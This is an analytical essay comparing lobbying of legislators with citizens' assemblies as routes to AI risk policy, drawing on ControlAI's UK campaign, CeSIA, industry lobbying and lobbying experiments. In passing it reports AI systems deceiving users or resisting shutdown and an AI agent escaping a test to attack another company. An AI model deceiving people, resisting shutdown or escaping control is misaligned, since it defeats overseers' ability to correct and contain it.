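# Persuading elites or consulting the public: two ways to make AI risk policy

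## The two approaches and the standards for judging them

An organisation with one year's funding that wants governments to reduce the risks of advanced AI can spend the money in two ways. It can hire a few policy specialists to meet legislators one by one, explain the danger and ask them to back a particular law. Or it can pay for a citizens' assembly, in which 50 or more ordinary people, picked by lottery to resemble the wider population, spend several days or weekends studying the question and then recommend what the government should do.

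The two approaches are close enough in cost to make this a real choice. *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?*, a guide from the British participation charity Involve, gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000. National assemblies can cost more. Ireland's parliament set up five in nine years for a total of over €6.8 million, according to Echo Live's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* (2025). The campaign group ControlAI has about three staff briefing UK parliamentarians, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a forum post written by members of a community that works with ControlAI. Three salaries for a year probably fall within Involve's range. Organisations other than governments can also convene assemblies. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents the conclusions of one that this Swiss university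 centre organised with partners in November 2025.

The two approaches differ more in what the money buys. An organisation that pays for briefings knows beforehand what its staff will ask for, but one that pays for an assembly and runs it honestly does not know what the members will say. They may decide that the risk is smaller than the funder believes, or that some other harm from AI should be addressed first.

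### What AI risk policy covers, and who shapes it

AI risk policy consists of laws, rules and agreements meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Much of it is still in draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) describes three serious proposals in the US Congress on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would also require approval before a model is released. In Britain, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment in March 2026 that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency.

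Few people have a say in how AI is developed and governed, partly because few have the facts. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do. The companies that do have this insight also have access to policymakers. At the UK's technology ministry, lgonza and a co-author counted 8.7 industry voices in AI meetings for every one from outside industry (they add that meeting companies is part of a minister's job, so the ratio alone doesn't prove undue influence). Companies also write proposals. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating its own draft of a federal bill to lawmakers. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène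 Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang argue that the pace of development depends on a few company heads and the US and Chinese governments, each afraid to slow down first. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites a 2025 survey in which 60 per cent of UK adults did not feel that they had meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

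### The two approaches defined

Elite persuasion means trying to change policy by convincing ministers, officials, legislators, advisers or company leaders directly. "Elite" here means anyone whose position lets them affect the decision, so a backbench MP who is neither rich nor famous qualifies. Political scientists use a similar term, inside lobbying, which Tresch (2021), in *Outside Lobbying*, defines as activity that aims to influence policymakers through direct interaction, for example on advisory boards or through personal contacts. The two overlap heavily, but elite persuasion also includes persuading company leaders, who hold no public office yet decide which systems get built, and it excludes influencing officials by means other than argument, such as promising a donation.

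Public deliberation means organised discussion in which ordinary people learn about an issue, weigh reasons and reach a considered judgement. A lecture does not qualify, because nobody asks the audience for a judgement, and neither does a referendum on its own, because people can vote without learning about the issue. Public deliberation usually takes place in a minipublic, a small group that organisers choose by lot to resemble the population. A citizens' assembly is a large minipublic, with 50 to 250 people according to Involve.

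The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, uses a similar definition in *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process*. It adds that members should spend significant time on the task, have help from facilitators, and produce collective recommendations. The head counts are conventions, and real cases stray from them. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a "civic assembly" of 40 residents in Snohomish County, Washington, who met over three weekends and approved 35 recommendations on how their local government should use AI. This was clearly public deliberation, but it also shows why it is important to check an assembly's remit, the question it has to answer, since a county's use of AI is a different subject from the control of frontier models.

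### Near relatives and borderline cases

Both approaches have neighbours that people easily mistake for them.

**Mass advocacy** mobilises many people behind a position that the organisers have already chosen, through petitions, protest, letters or votes. Its influence comes largely from numbers. A legislator who receives 500 letters learns that voters care about an issue and may remember it on polling day, however good or bad the letters' arguments are. In Britain, ControlAI combines elite persuasion with mass advocacy by also giving citizens tools for contacting politicians, and its UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails. Suppose that an MP hears a briefing and receives constituents' emails on the same day. The briefing is elite persuasion because it gives the MP a reason to think a claim is true, while the emails are mass advocacy because they give the MP a reason to think it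 is popular, even if the same office planned both. It may be impossible to tell what decided the MP's position, which makes it hard to credit a result to briefings alone. The emails are not public deliberation either, since the senders joined a campaign whose aim was already fixed.

**Opinion polls** record what a sample of people think at one moment. A good poll represents the population better, statistically, than an assembly of a few dozen can. But the respondents may never have thought about the subject before the question arrived, and Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, says that polling gives only broad indicators of how the public might judge different proposals for AI rules. The hard case here is the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample before and after its members have studied and discussed an issue. On paper the result looks like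 any other poll: private answers, percentages, no agreed text. It still belongs with public deliberation, because the second set of answers comes after learning and argument. (The OECD's wording, which asks for collective recommendations, would make it harder to place.)

**Open consultations** invite anyone to comment, and respondents don't have to hear one another's views. As the OECD points out, comment periods favour established organisations, which have the time and staff to write submissions, and open calls in general tend to draw older, better educated and more affluent people.

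Landemore's proposal in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* is harder to classify. It would use AI models to ask hundreds of millions of their users about the technology's future and synthesise the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI. Anthropic has already run a roughly similar exercise, in which an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users in one week. Talking to a chatbot may well make people think harder than filling in a web form would. But this stage is a consultation, as Landemore also calls it, because participants never answer one another and a model reconciles their views. The proposal moves to deliberation in the next stage, when participants would talk to each other online in real time, with AI facilitators.

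**Stakeholder meetings** bring together people with a recognised interest or expertise in the matter, often as representatives of organisations such as companies, unions, charities or universities. The University of Edinburgh held a borderline case this spring, a one-day "stakeholder assembly" in which 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic society and the wider public took part in structured discussion with expert input. The method was deliberative, but the participants were mostly not a cross-section of the public. The results therefore show what a mixed group of professionals and some citizens could agree on, which is useful but different from what a typical group of residents would conclude. One of the event's main recommendations was a standing citizens' assembly on AI, which suggests that those involved did not consider the event itself to be a citizens'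 assembly.

### Well informed, legitimate, durable

A policy is well informed if the people who made it understood the relevant facts: what AI systems can do, how harm might come about, and what the proposed measure would change. Facts about people are also relevant, such as which benefits they would give up for more safety. Secrecy at AI companies makes this standard hard to meet under either approach. For unreleased models, a staff member briefing an MP and an expert addressing an assembly both depend largely on what the developers choose to disclose.

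Legitimacy has two senses, which need separate tests. An authority has normative legitimacy if its claim to decide is justified. A survey cannot settle that question, which requires an argument about, for example, elections, consent, equal standing or competence (whether competence alone is enough is an old dispute about expert rule). An authority has perceived legitimacy if the people affected, including those who dislike the result, accept that it may decide, which can be measured. Writers on AI often conflate the two. For instance, the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* warns that AI governance without public engagement will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. The backlash is a prediction about behaviour, but the lack of legitimacy could be a moral claim that would hold even without a backlash.

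The senses do not always coincide. Landemore notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women in the room, and that later generations built on those documents and corrected the exclusion over time. Wide acceptance of such a constitution in its own day would not have justified the exclusion. Conversely, a properly elected parliament may have the right to pass a law that half the country refuses to accept as parliament's business. In *Citizen participation*, the OECD gives several reasons for involving citizens. One is that people who can follow and influence a decision will understand it better and support hard choices more readily. This is a causal claim, which evidence can support or undermine.

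A policy is durable if it survives changes of government, organised opposition and loss of attention with its substance intact. A law can stay on the books but lose its substance if its regulator loses its budget or amendments remove its main requirements. AI risk policy has lost attention in the past few years. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, points to a series of international summits that began in Britain in November 2023 as the "AI Safety Summit" and by early 2025 had become the Paris "AI Action Summit", where the US vice president said he had not come to talk about AI safety. A policy that depended only on ministers' interest would have been at risk during that period.

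Meeting one standard does not guarantee another, as a few invented cases show:

- An AI company drafts a testing rule, gets every technical detail right, and a ministry adopts it unchanged. The rule is well informed, but other people have good grounds to ask why the regulated party held the pen.
- An elected legislature, after an open debate, limits the computing power that developers may use to train a model, just as they learn to get the same abilities from much less. The limit is legitimate and misses its target.
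- A president signs a careful, lawful and popular order on AI safety, and the next president revokes it within a week.
- A licensing scheme happens to keep new competitors out. The established firms defend it for decades, long after its safety rationale has gone. It is durable, and that is about all one can say for it.

### Uptake and speed

These standards apply to policies, but most proposals never become policies. Uptake is the extent to which a government adopts a recommendation because it was made. If a minister had already decided to do what an assembly recommends, uptake is close to nil even if the government adopts the recommendation in full. The same test applies to briefings. A legislator's signature on a statement is a step towards a law, and an amendment on the order paper is a further step, but neither means the law has passed.

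The OECD sets conditions for public participation that in effect test whether a government could act on the results. Citizens must have room to influence the decision, senior leaders must be genuinely committed to considering what citizens say, and the process must begin before the decision is made. Otherwise, the OECD warns, participation can disappoint people and damage their trust in government. An advocacy organisation that funds an assembly by itself can pay for the rooms, experts and facilitators, but it cannot buy a minister's commitment to respond.

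Speed is the other precondition, because even good advice is useless if it arrives after the decision or the harm. Governments sometimes move in weeks. On 4 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An assembly that meets over several weekends could not have been recruited, taught and heard in that time. Landemore, a leading advocate of assemblies, says that in-person deliberation around the world would be the right course if there were a few years to do it, but concedes that there may not be. This is the reason for the proposal to start with the quick online consultation and let slower bodies amend its results later. Whittlestone instead suggests preparing policies while governments are not interested, so that they are ready when an incident or a new capability changes that.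 An assembly could do this work as well as a think tank could, if someone commissioned it early enough.

Neither uptake nor speed makes a policy good. A government can adopt a foolish recommendation promptly and in full.

### Who is addressed, and who sets the aim

Two differences underlie all these distinctions. Elite persuasion addresses people who already hold power, and the advocate sets the aim before the conversation starts. ControlAI's staff, for example, meet legislators to seek their agreement to binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Public deliberation addresses people who hold no special power, and they set the aim within the remit. Whoever writes the question greatly affects how much freedom the members have, since it could be how AI should be made safe or whether anyone should build superintelligent AI at all.

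Setting an aim is also a smaller job than designing the whole policy. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that an assembly can develop robust norms about safety and responsibility, but is poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures, because that takes specialised knowledge and might require sharing information that is dangerous to spread. On that view, an assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave specialists to work out which tests would keep a model within that limit.

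Because the approaches differ in these respects, an organisation can use both. It can persuade a minister to commission an assembly and promise a reply, or it can take an assembly's finished recommendations to legislators who did not take part. Landemore's essay uses elite persuasion in the first way, appealing directly to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to pay for a worldwide public consultation. Lobbyists have long mixed their methods in a comparable way. Tresch finds that most interest groups add some appeals to the public to their direct contacts with policymakers, although some scholars warn that public pressure can damage those contacts. Combining briefings with an assembly carries a further risk. If an organisation's staff are already asking legislators for a particular law, the assembly's members, and later its critics, may doubt that the question was ever open.

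## How AI risk advocates persuade lawmakers and officials

AI risk advocates can reach decision-makers through several channels, some of which leave no public record. Private advice to officials is the least visible. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a think tank that works with ministries and international bodies, estimates that outsiders don't see 70 per cent of its work. Most of this unseen work consists of memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker.

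This work is slow. An adviser learns what an official is dealing with that month and sends a short note about it, or an introduction to someone useful, even if the subject has little to do with catastrophic risk. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the adviser's own concern, and by then has some reason to trust the adviser's answer. The results tend to be small additions to official texts. For example, CeSIA worked on the questions that AI companies answer under the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme that began at the G7, and made sure some covered whistleblower protection and the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable.

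Advocates can also help sympathetic people into government jobs. Training programmes such as Horizon, Talos and ML4Good have placed a few participants in institutions that handle AI policy. An official may draft the paper that a minister reads. But that person now works for the government, so the advocates can't count on any particular result.

Briefings of legislators are easier to observe because legislators sometimes mention them. In a December 2025 debate on AI safety, an MP thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for help in preparing and urged all MPs to read the briefing PauseAI had sent them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

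Expert statements, such as joint letters and testimony, give legislators a reason to believe what campaigners tell them. In September 2026, Koopman's *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (2026) reported that Parliament had invited Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, to give evidence. In October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told a Commons committee about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Members put this evidence directly to representatives of four AI companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

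Advocates can supply the wording of a law. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, writes that they often have only two to five staff. A finished amendment saves such an office drafting work that it might never find time for.

Campaign money is not itself elite persuasion, but in the US advocates on both sides now use it alongside their arguments.

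### Insiders and outsiders

People who do this work often divide it into an insider game and an outsider game. Outsiders use the press, open letters and online video, say plainly that AI could cause human extinction, and hope the message eventually reaches policymakers. Insiders speak directly to the officials in charge of AI in a given administration, choose their words carefully and accept small gains. ControlAI falls between the two, because its staff meet legislators in private but ask them to take a public position.

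CeSIA's case for insider work rests on French institutions. The EU's AI Act has already settled much of the law, and a directly elected president appoints a prime minister who is usually not a member of parliament. So CeSIA's co-founder thinks time is better spent talking to the two or three people who matter in the executive than trying to win over a whole parliament. The co-founder accepts that Britain is different. Prime ministers there come from the legislature and backbenchers can force a government to act, which is roughly the theory behind ControlAI's strategy.

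Advocates can also take more risks when they have more people to approach. A campaigner with 650 MPs to approach can start by talking about extinction, lose some of them and move on to the others. An adviser who depends on three or four officials may lose them all after one bad meeting, because they know one another.

Executive access is also fragile. CeSIA admits that this access depends on who is in the cabinet and will most likely disappear on election day. ControlAI's staff had briefed the prime minister's office by the spring of 2026, but by the end of July Britain had a new prime minister. Legislators can lose their seats too. The Conservative Environment Network's caucus had more than 130 Conservative MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election, according to lgonza. A campaign with supporters in every party has some protection against such losses.

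Insiders and outsiders disagree most about candour. CeSIA judges its work partly by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite ideas they already found acceptable, so a high count may only show that the adviser stayed within existing opinion. CeSIA takes the objection seriously, and its experience partly supports it. About ten civil society groups, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" on AI, once left every specific risk out of a joint submission to an international consultation because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission.

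ControlAI used the word "extinction" in its campaign statement. García Martínez recalls that when staff first showed the statement to MPs and aides, everyone told them nobody would sign anything containing that word. More than 100 parliamentarians later signed it. Insiders reasonably reply that campaigners for a total ban may neglect more modest measures, such as mandatory incident reporting, that have a serious chance of passing now.

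### ControlAI's campaign in the UK Parliament

ControlAI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Its British campaign, the best-documented case of persuading elites about AI risk, has gone through five steps.

ControlAI knew nobody in Parliament, so its staff began by cold-contacting as many members as they could. García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them to parliamentarians in person. About 42 per cent of the sample were MPs, 35 per cent were peers and 22 per cent sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. Many were surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive their users or resist shutdown without being programmed to.

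The third step was to get signatures on a short statement. Signatories note that prominent scientists and company heads regard the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. They do not call for a ban, although ControlAI now argues for one when it talks to them.

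ControlAI then encouraged supporters to speak in public, through debates, newspaper articles and questions to ministers. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" ControlAI's staff have since tried to suggest practical steps earlier in conversations.

The fifth step was the emergency shutdown amendment of March 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, drafted it with ControlAI's input and tabled it as new clause 12 (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The shutdown power would apply when critical infrastructure, national security or human life was under large-scale threat. NC12 would also require the minister to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

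By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had gathered 125 signatories, in what lgonza and a co-author count as 16 months' work. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI employed between 9 and 15 people over the period, about three of whom worked on the UK Parliament. The House of Lords had also held two debates on superintelligence.

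About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who came to a meeting without already supporting the campaign went on to sign. This rate is high, but politicians who agreed to meet were probably more open to the subject than colleagues who ignored the invitation. Meetings also can't account for all 125 signatures. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and 48.5 per cent of 160 is about 78, so perhaps a third of the signatories signed before a meeting or without one. lgonza estimates that constituents' emails explain only five to ten of those.

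García Martínez's description of how support grew may explain most of the rest. The first ten parliamentarians were the hardest to win over, because nobody wanted to go first. The number of supporters then rose steadily with each briefing, to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and the campaign spread partly by itself.

### How the campaign compares with others

Two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, wrote the published evaluation of this campaign, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. They disclose these ties, but they are not neutral observers. They compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including the Big Ask, which preceded the Climate Change Act of 2008, and conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate of any.

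The ranking depends on the start date and, more importantly, on which politicians are counted. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months earlier than the evaluation does, which would lengthen the period from 16 months to about 20. Only about 46 of the 125 signatories were MPs (7 per cent of the Commons), or just under three a month even over the shorter period. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign, recruited MPs at about the same rate, with 192 in five and a half years. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 in a year, or more than seven a month.

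Both of those campaigns had an easier start. Zero Hour began after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency, and 61 per cent of the public supported a referendum before the People's Pledge existed. When ControlAI launched, only one sitting legislator worldwide had signed a statement about extinction from AI. ControlAI's result is impressive mainly because the subject was so unfamiliar. It is unclear whether the signatures will lead to anything, and lgonza acknowledges that they are not enacted policy.

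### What had changed by late 2026

In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number of supporters at more than 125, but some of them soon asked for much more. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, urged the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it in a letter that ControlAI published. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's reply that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and few bills introduced that way pass without government support.

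NC12 had not become law by May, and the Commons had not yet considered it. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed a "power to stop" among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, which suggests no equivalent power was in force.

The subject had nonetheless become more prominent in Parliament. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI on 19 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). That is close to what ControlAI's supporters have been saying, but still some way from binding regulation.

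It is hard to tell how much of this ControlAI caused. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* credits the group with "sparking" the two Lords debates, while García Martínez writes only that members raised the threat there. PauseAI was also briefing MPs, and other events may also have played a part. In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face, and the Commons committee opened its inquiry after a week of whistleblower testimony and resignations. Only a randomised test, in which a campaign briefed some MPs and not others, could isolate the effect of the briefings.

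A signature also has limited influence on what a legislator does next. Sobel chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, and Desmond Swayne, another ControlAI signatory, sits on it. Yet in the committee's September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the chapter on the issues dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and the right to a legal remedy.

### The opposing lobby

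AI companies were lobbying throughout the same period, mostly at a higher level. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers disclosed at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry, while ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting. The technology ministry held 314 of the industry meetings, about five a week. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined.

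These figures, which lgonza and a co-author compiled from official disclosures, are not directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and industry on ministers. They also leave out a lot. British MPs don't have to publish their meetings, so nobody knows how often companies brief the same backbenchers. In the US, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed a combined 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to an estimate that García Martínez quotes, though companies of that size lobby on many issues besides AI.

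The usual worry about such access is regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that results from industry's influence and goes against the public interest. This definition excludes a useful safety test that a company persuaded a ministry to adopt, and a bad law that no company lobbied for.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry exerts influence. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means steering policymakers towards some problems and away from others, or getting them to adopt the industry's own standards and measurements. Thirteen named direct advocacy aimed at legislators, ten named influence over academics, and nine named companies' control of information that governments lack. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or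 none, whereas the classic 1971 theory was about established firms seeking strict rules to keep out competitors. The interviews record the experts' perceptions and can't establish how often a company changed a decision.

Several items on this list would also describe the work of AI risk advocates, who brief legislators, help people into government jobs and try to change which risks officials discuss. Advocates would answer that they serve the public interest, while a company serves its shareholders. That is a real difference in motive, but the public can't easily check either side's motives when the conversation is private.

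### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

American advocates also compete through super-PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. García Martínez reports that before the 2026 midterms, technology companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million across two new super-PACs to unseat politicians they thought didn't support AI development enough. The amount they actually spent may differ.

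Public First, a network with ties to the advocacy group ARI, favours AI safety rules. It fought the industry-aligned Leading the Future over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores was the safety candidate. In his July 2026 essay *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht puts the spending on Bores's behalf at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start.

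Leicht thinks the contest did harm beyond one district. Once AI money arrives, the whole race becomes about AI, and an opponent can often cancel the effect for a fraction of the cost by making the spending a scandal. Congressional leaders have responded by encouraging members to take no position on AI. If Leicht is right, spending by the safety side has made the work of the people who brief those members harder.

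Advocates sometimes pressure possible allies too. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would have strengthened federal oversight of frontier AI in exchange for overriding many state laws. ARI ran advertisements attacking Trahan over the override, without mentioning the safety provisions. Leicht, who liked the draft, worries that legislators who care about safety but disagree with the main advocacy groups will learn to keep quiet. There is also a case for ARI's strategy, because a better deal may become possible as public concern grows.

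AI risk advocates will probably get more money, because employees of AI companies that go public will soon have large sums to give away, and many of them care about safety. This will make it harder to say which side represents the industry.

### Do decision-makers lack information?

Briefings make sense if decision-makers would act differently once they understood the danger, and some clearly lack relevant knowledge. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Another office asked for help explaining what a data centre is. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that fewer than 1 per cent discussed existential risk, although about 7 per cent raised some concern about loss of control. Failing to mention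 a risk is weaker evidence of ignorance than asking a confused question, however, because some groups that worry about these risks deliberately leave them out.

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argued in 2025 that the time for informing politicians had largely passed, at least in the countries that matter most for AI. The approach had worked in 2023, when politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were glad to hear from experts. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met repeatedly with prominent safety advocates and later founded the AI Safety Institute and hosted the first safety summit. By 2025, Leicht wrote, politicians knew more about AI, though less than they believed. Experts had also lost their neutrality. An aide could find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a contested California safety bill, and dismiss their advice for that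 reason.

On this view, advocates lack political leverage. Voters support AI safety rules in polls but rank other issues far higher, and no major party has made AI safety a signature issue. The rules are also too costly to the economy and too politically risky to pass quietly with bipartisan support.

Events in Britain since then fit part of this argument. ControlAI won most of its signatories after Leicht wrote, so many backbenchers evidently had not yet formed a first impression. But Burnham's government had heard the argument for a ban from more than 70 parliamentarians and turned it down. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that in October the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. That looks like a dispute over priorities, which another briefing would be unlikely to settle.

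Advocates who regard political will as the bottleneck accept some of this. CeSIA's co-founder agrees that one meeting changes almost nothing, and concludes that officials need to hear the same message several times from people who are independent of one another. If politicians distrust particular experts, that is a reason to send different ones. The co-founder also argues that governments already neglect measures that nobody needs to research further, such as compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. García Martínez likewise wants more resources for advocacy, citing an estimate of three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. (Both work for organisations that would benefit, as the co-founder openly says of CeSIA.)

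An accident may not create the political will to act on AI risk unless people have already explained what such an event would mean. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, officials who met with CeSIA took cyberattacks more seriously but did not go on to consider loss of control, and some suspected the restriction was a marketing exercise.

These replies address ignorance and distrust better than they address leverage. CeSIA can show a minister's adviser a poll in which French respondents favoured red lines for AI by nine to one, and say that the measure carries no political risk. But Leicht considers approval in a poll too weak to move a politician. CeSIA's co-founder once believed that the general public had no power, but no longer does. The co-founder now points to child safety, which experts did not rank first but which public concern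 has pushed to the top of the AI agenda in several countries.

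## What experiments show about lobbying and expert advice

When advocates say that a briefing "influenced" a politician, they can mean that the politician agreed to a meeting, came to believe something new, took a different position in public, or helped to change the law. Success at one step doesn't guarantee the next. An MP can accept that AI might escape human control and still vote with the party whip. Researchers have run randomised experiments on each step, mostly on topics with little connection to AI. There is little evidence about national laws, because a country has only one parliament to study.

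### Getting a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment from the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, about a bill to ban a chemical. A random third of the offices received an email describing them as "local campaign donors", and the rest received the same email with "local constituents" instead.

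The wording made little difference to whether an office offered a meeting. About as many offices did so for donors (48.4 per cent) as for constituents (43.3 per cent), and the gap could easily be due to chance. But the wording did affect who attended. Donors met a senior person (the legislator, the chief of staff or another top aide) in 12 of 64 offices (18.8 per cent), more than three times the rate for constituents, who did so in 7 of 127 (5.5 per cent). Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, though with so few such meetings the true ratio could be a good deal smaller or larger.

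The email didn't claim that anyone had given money to the legislator it was sent to, and a large donation to that legislator would probably gain more access than a mention of donors in an email. Offices may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. Either way, the experiment is only about access. Nine legislators later co-sponsored the bill, the same share of each group, and some of them had never answered the request.

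An AI safety group with no donors to mention can therefore expect a hearing fairly often, but usually from a junior aide. It may not need technical material to get attention. Researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy, some with a story about AI and others with expert information, and recorded who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that the stories worked just as well. But a click is a weak sign of interest and doesn't show what anyone in the office came to think.

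### Changing a belief

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether research changes officials' minds. They recruited 764 officials, most of them mayors, from 579 Brazilian municipalities. Each official first guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered the result of a real trial of such a programme, at a price in lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. Officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result. Those who saw one revised their guesses roughly like this:

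new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × trial result

On average, officials moved about a third of the way from their first guess to the trial's result (w ≈ 1/3). About a quarter didn't move at all. There was little sign that officials favoured results that confirmed what they already thought.

The officials were less good at judging the strength of the evidence. A trial in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Under standard assumptions, a rational reader would weigh the Colombian result, relative to their prior beliefs, about 11 times as heavily as the Jamaican one. The officials weighed it only 1.8 times as heavily.

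Nobody can run a trial of superintelligence, so advisers who brief legislators on AI have to rely on laboratory demonstrations, forecasts and the opinions of scientists, which legislators can't compare by sample size. If officials underrate the difference between a large trial and a small one, they will probably also struggle to tell a careful argument about loss of control from a careless one.

### Changing a position or a vote

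Legislators may not act on what they learn. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures and randomly chose which legislators would receive policy information about bills already under consideration. The information did not make legislators significantly more likely to support a bill in any of the four experiments.

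The first experiment is the closest to a briefing on AI risk. The advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature, met members in their offices to explain bills on veterans' affairs. Each member heard explanations of four bills chosen at random from 16. Members co-sponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills the advocate was assigned to explain to them, compared with 16.3 per cent in the control group. The advocate managed to see 22 of the 24 assigned members, so lack of access can't explain the result.

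Other members received the same information from a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff, and co-sponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that information can change positions but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears, because two popular bills happened to come up too often in the staffer's briefings. Adjusting for this reduces the effect from about 10 percentage points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. The better evidence is an experiment Zelizer ran with the same staffer a year earlier, which raised co-sponsorship by about 5 points.

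The other three experiments were weaker tests. A college's lobbyist, and later the head of a trade association, emailed about 200 legislators on higher education funding and asked for supportive tweets. Few AI campaigners would expect much from an email like that. Hardly anyone tweeted, and in the last experiment nobody did, with or without the information.

Two other experiments that Camp and colleagues summarise suggest that the messenger and the setting matter. In one, a phone call from an interest group didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have. In the other, lobbying legislators' aides raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points when the lobbyist took the aide out to dinner, but had no effect when they met inside the capitol building.

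Information about voters may influence legislators more than information about policy. Legislators often misjudge opinion in their own districts, and an earlier American study found that they voted more in line with constituents after seeing local survey results. This lends some support to CeSIA's practice of showing polls to ministers' advisers, although an MP learns less from a national poll than from one of their own constituency.

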